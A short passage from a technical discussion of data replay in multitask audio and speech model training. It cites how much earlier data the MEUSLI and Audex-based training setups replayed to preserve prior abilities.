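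Smaller amounts of replay can work. The speech recogniser in *MEUSLI* kept most of its Spanish ability with replay of 1,000 recordings per language. Kong and colleagues replayed much more data, repeating all of Audex's sound-generation data in the last supervised stage. That data made up more than half of the stage's audio-task tokens. When text is also counted, only about 15% of the stage's tokens came from the tasks added in that stage, which were transcription, translation and questions about audio.
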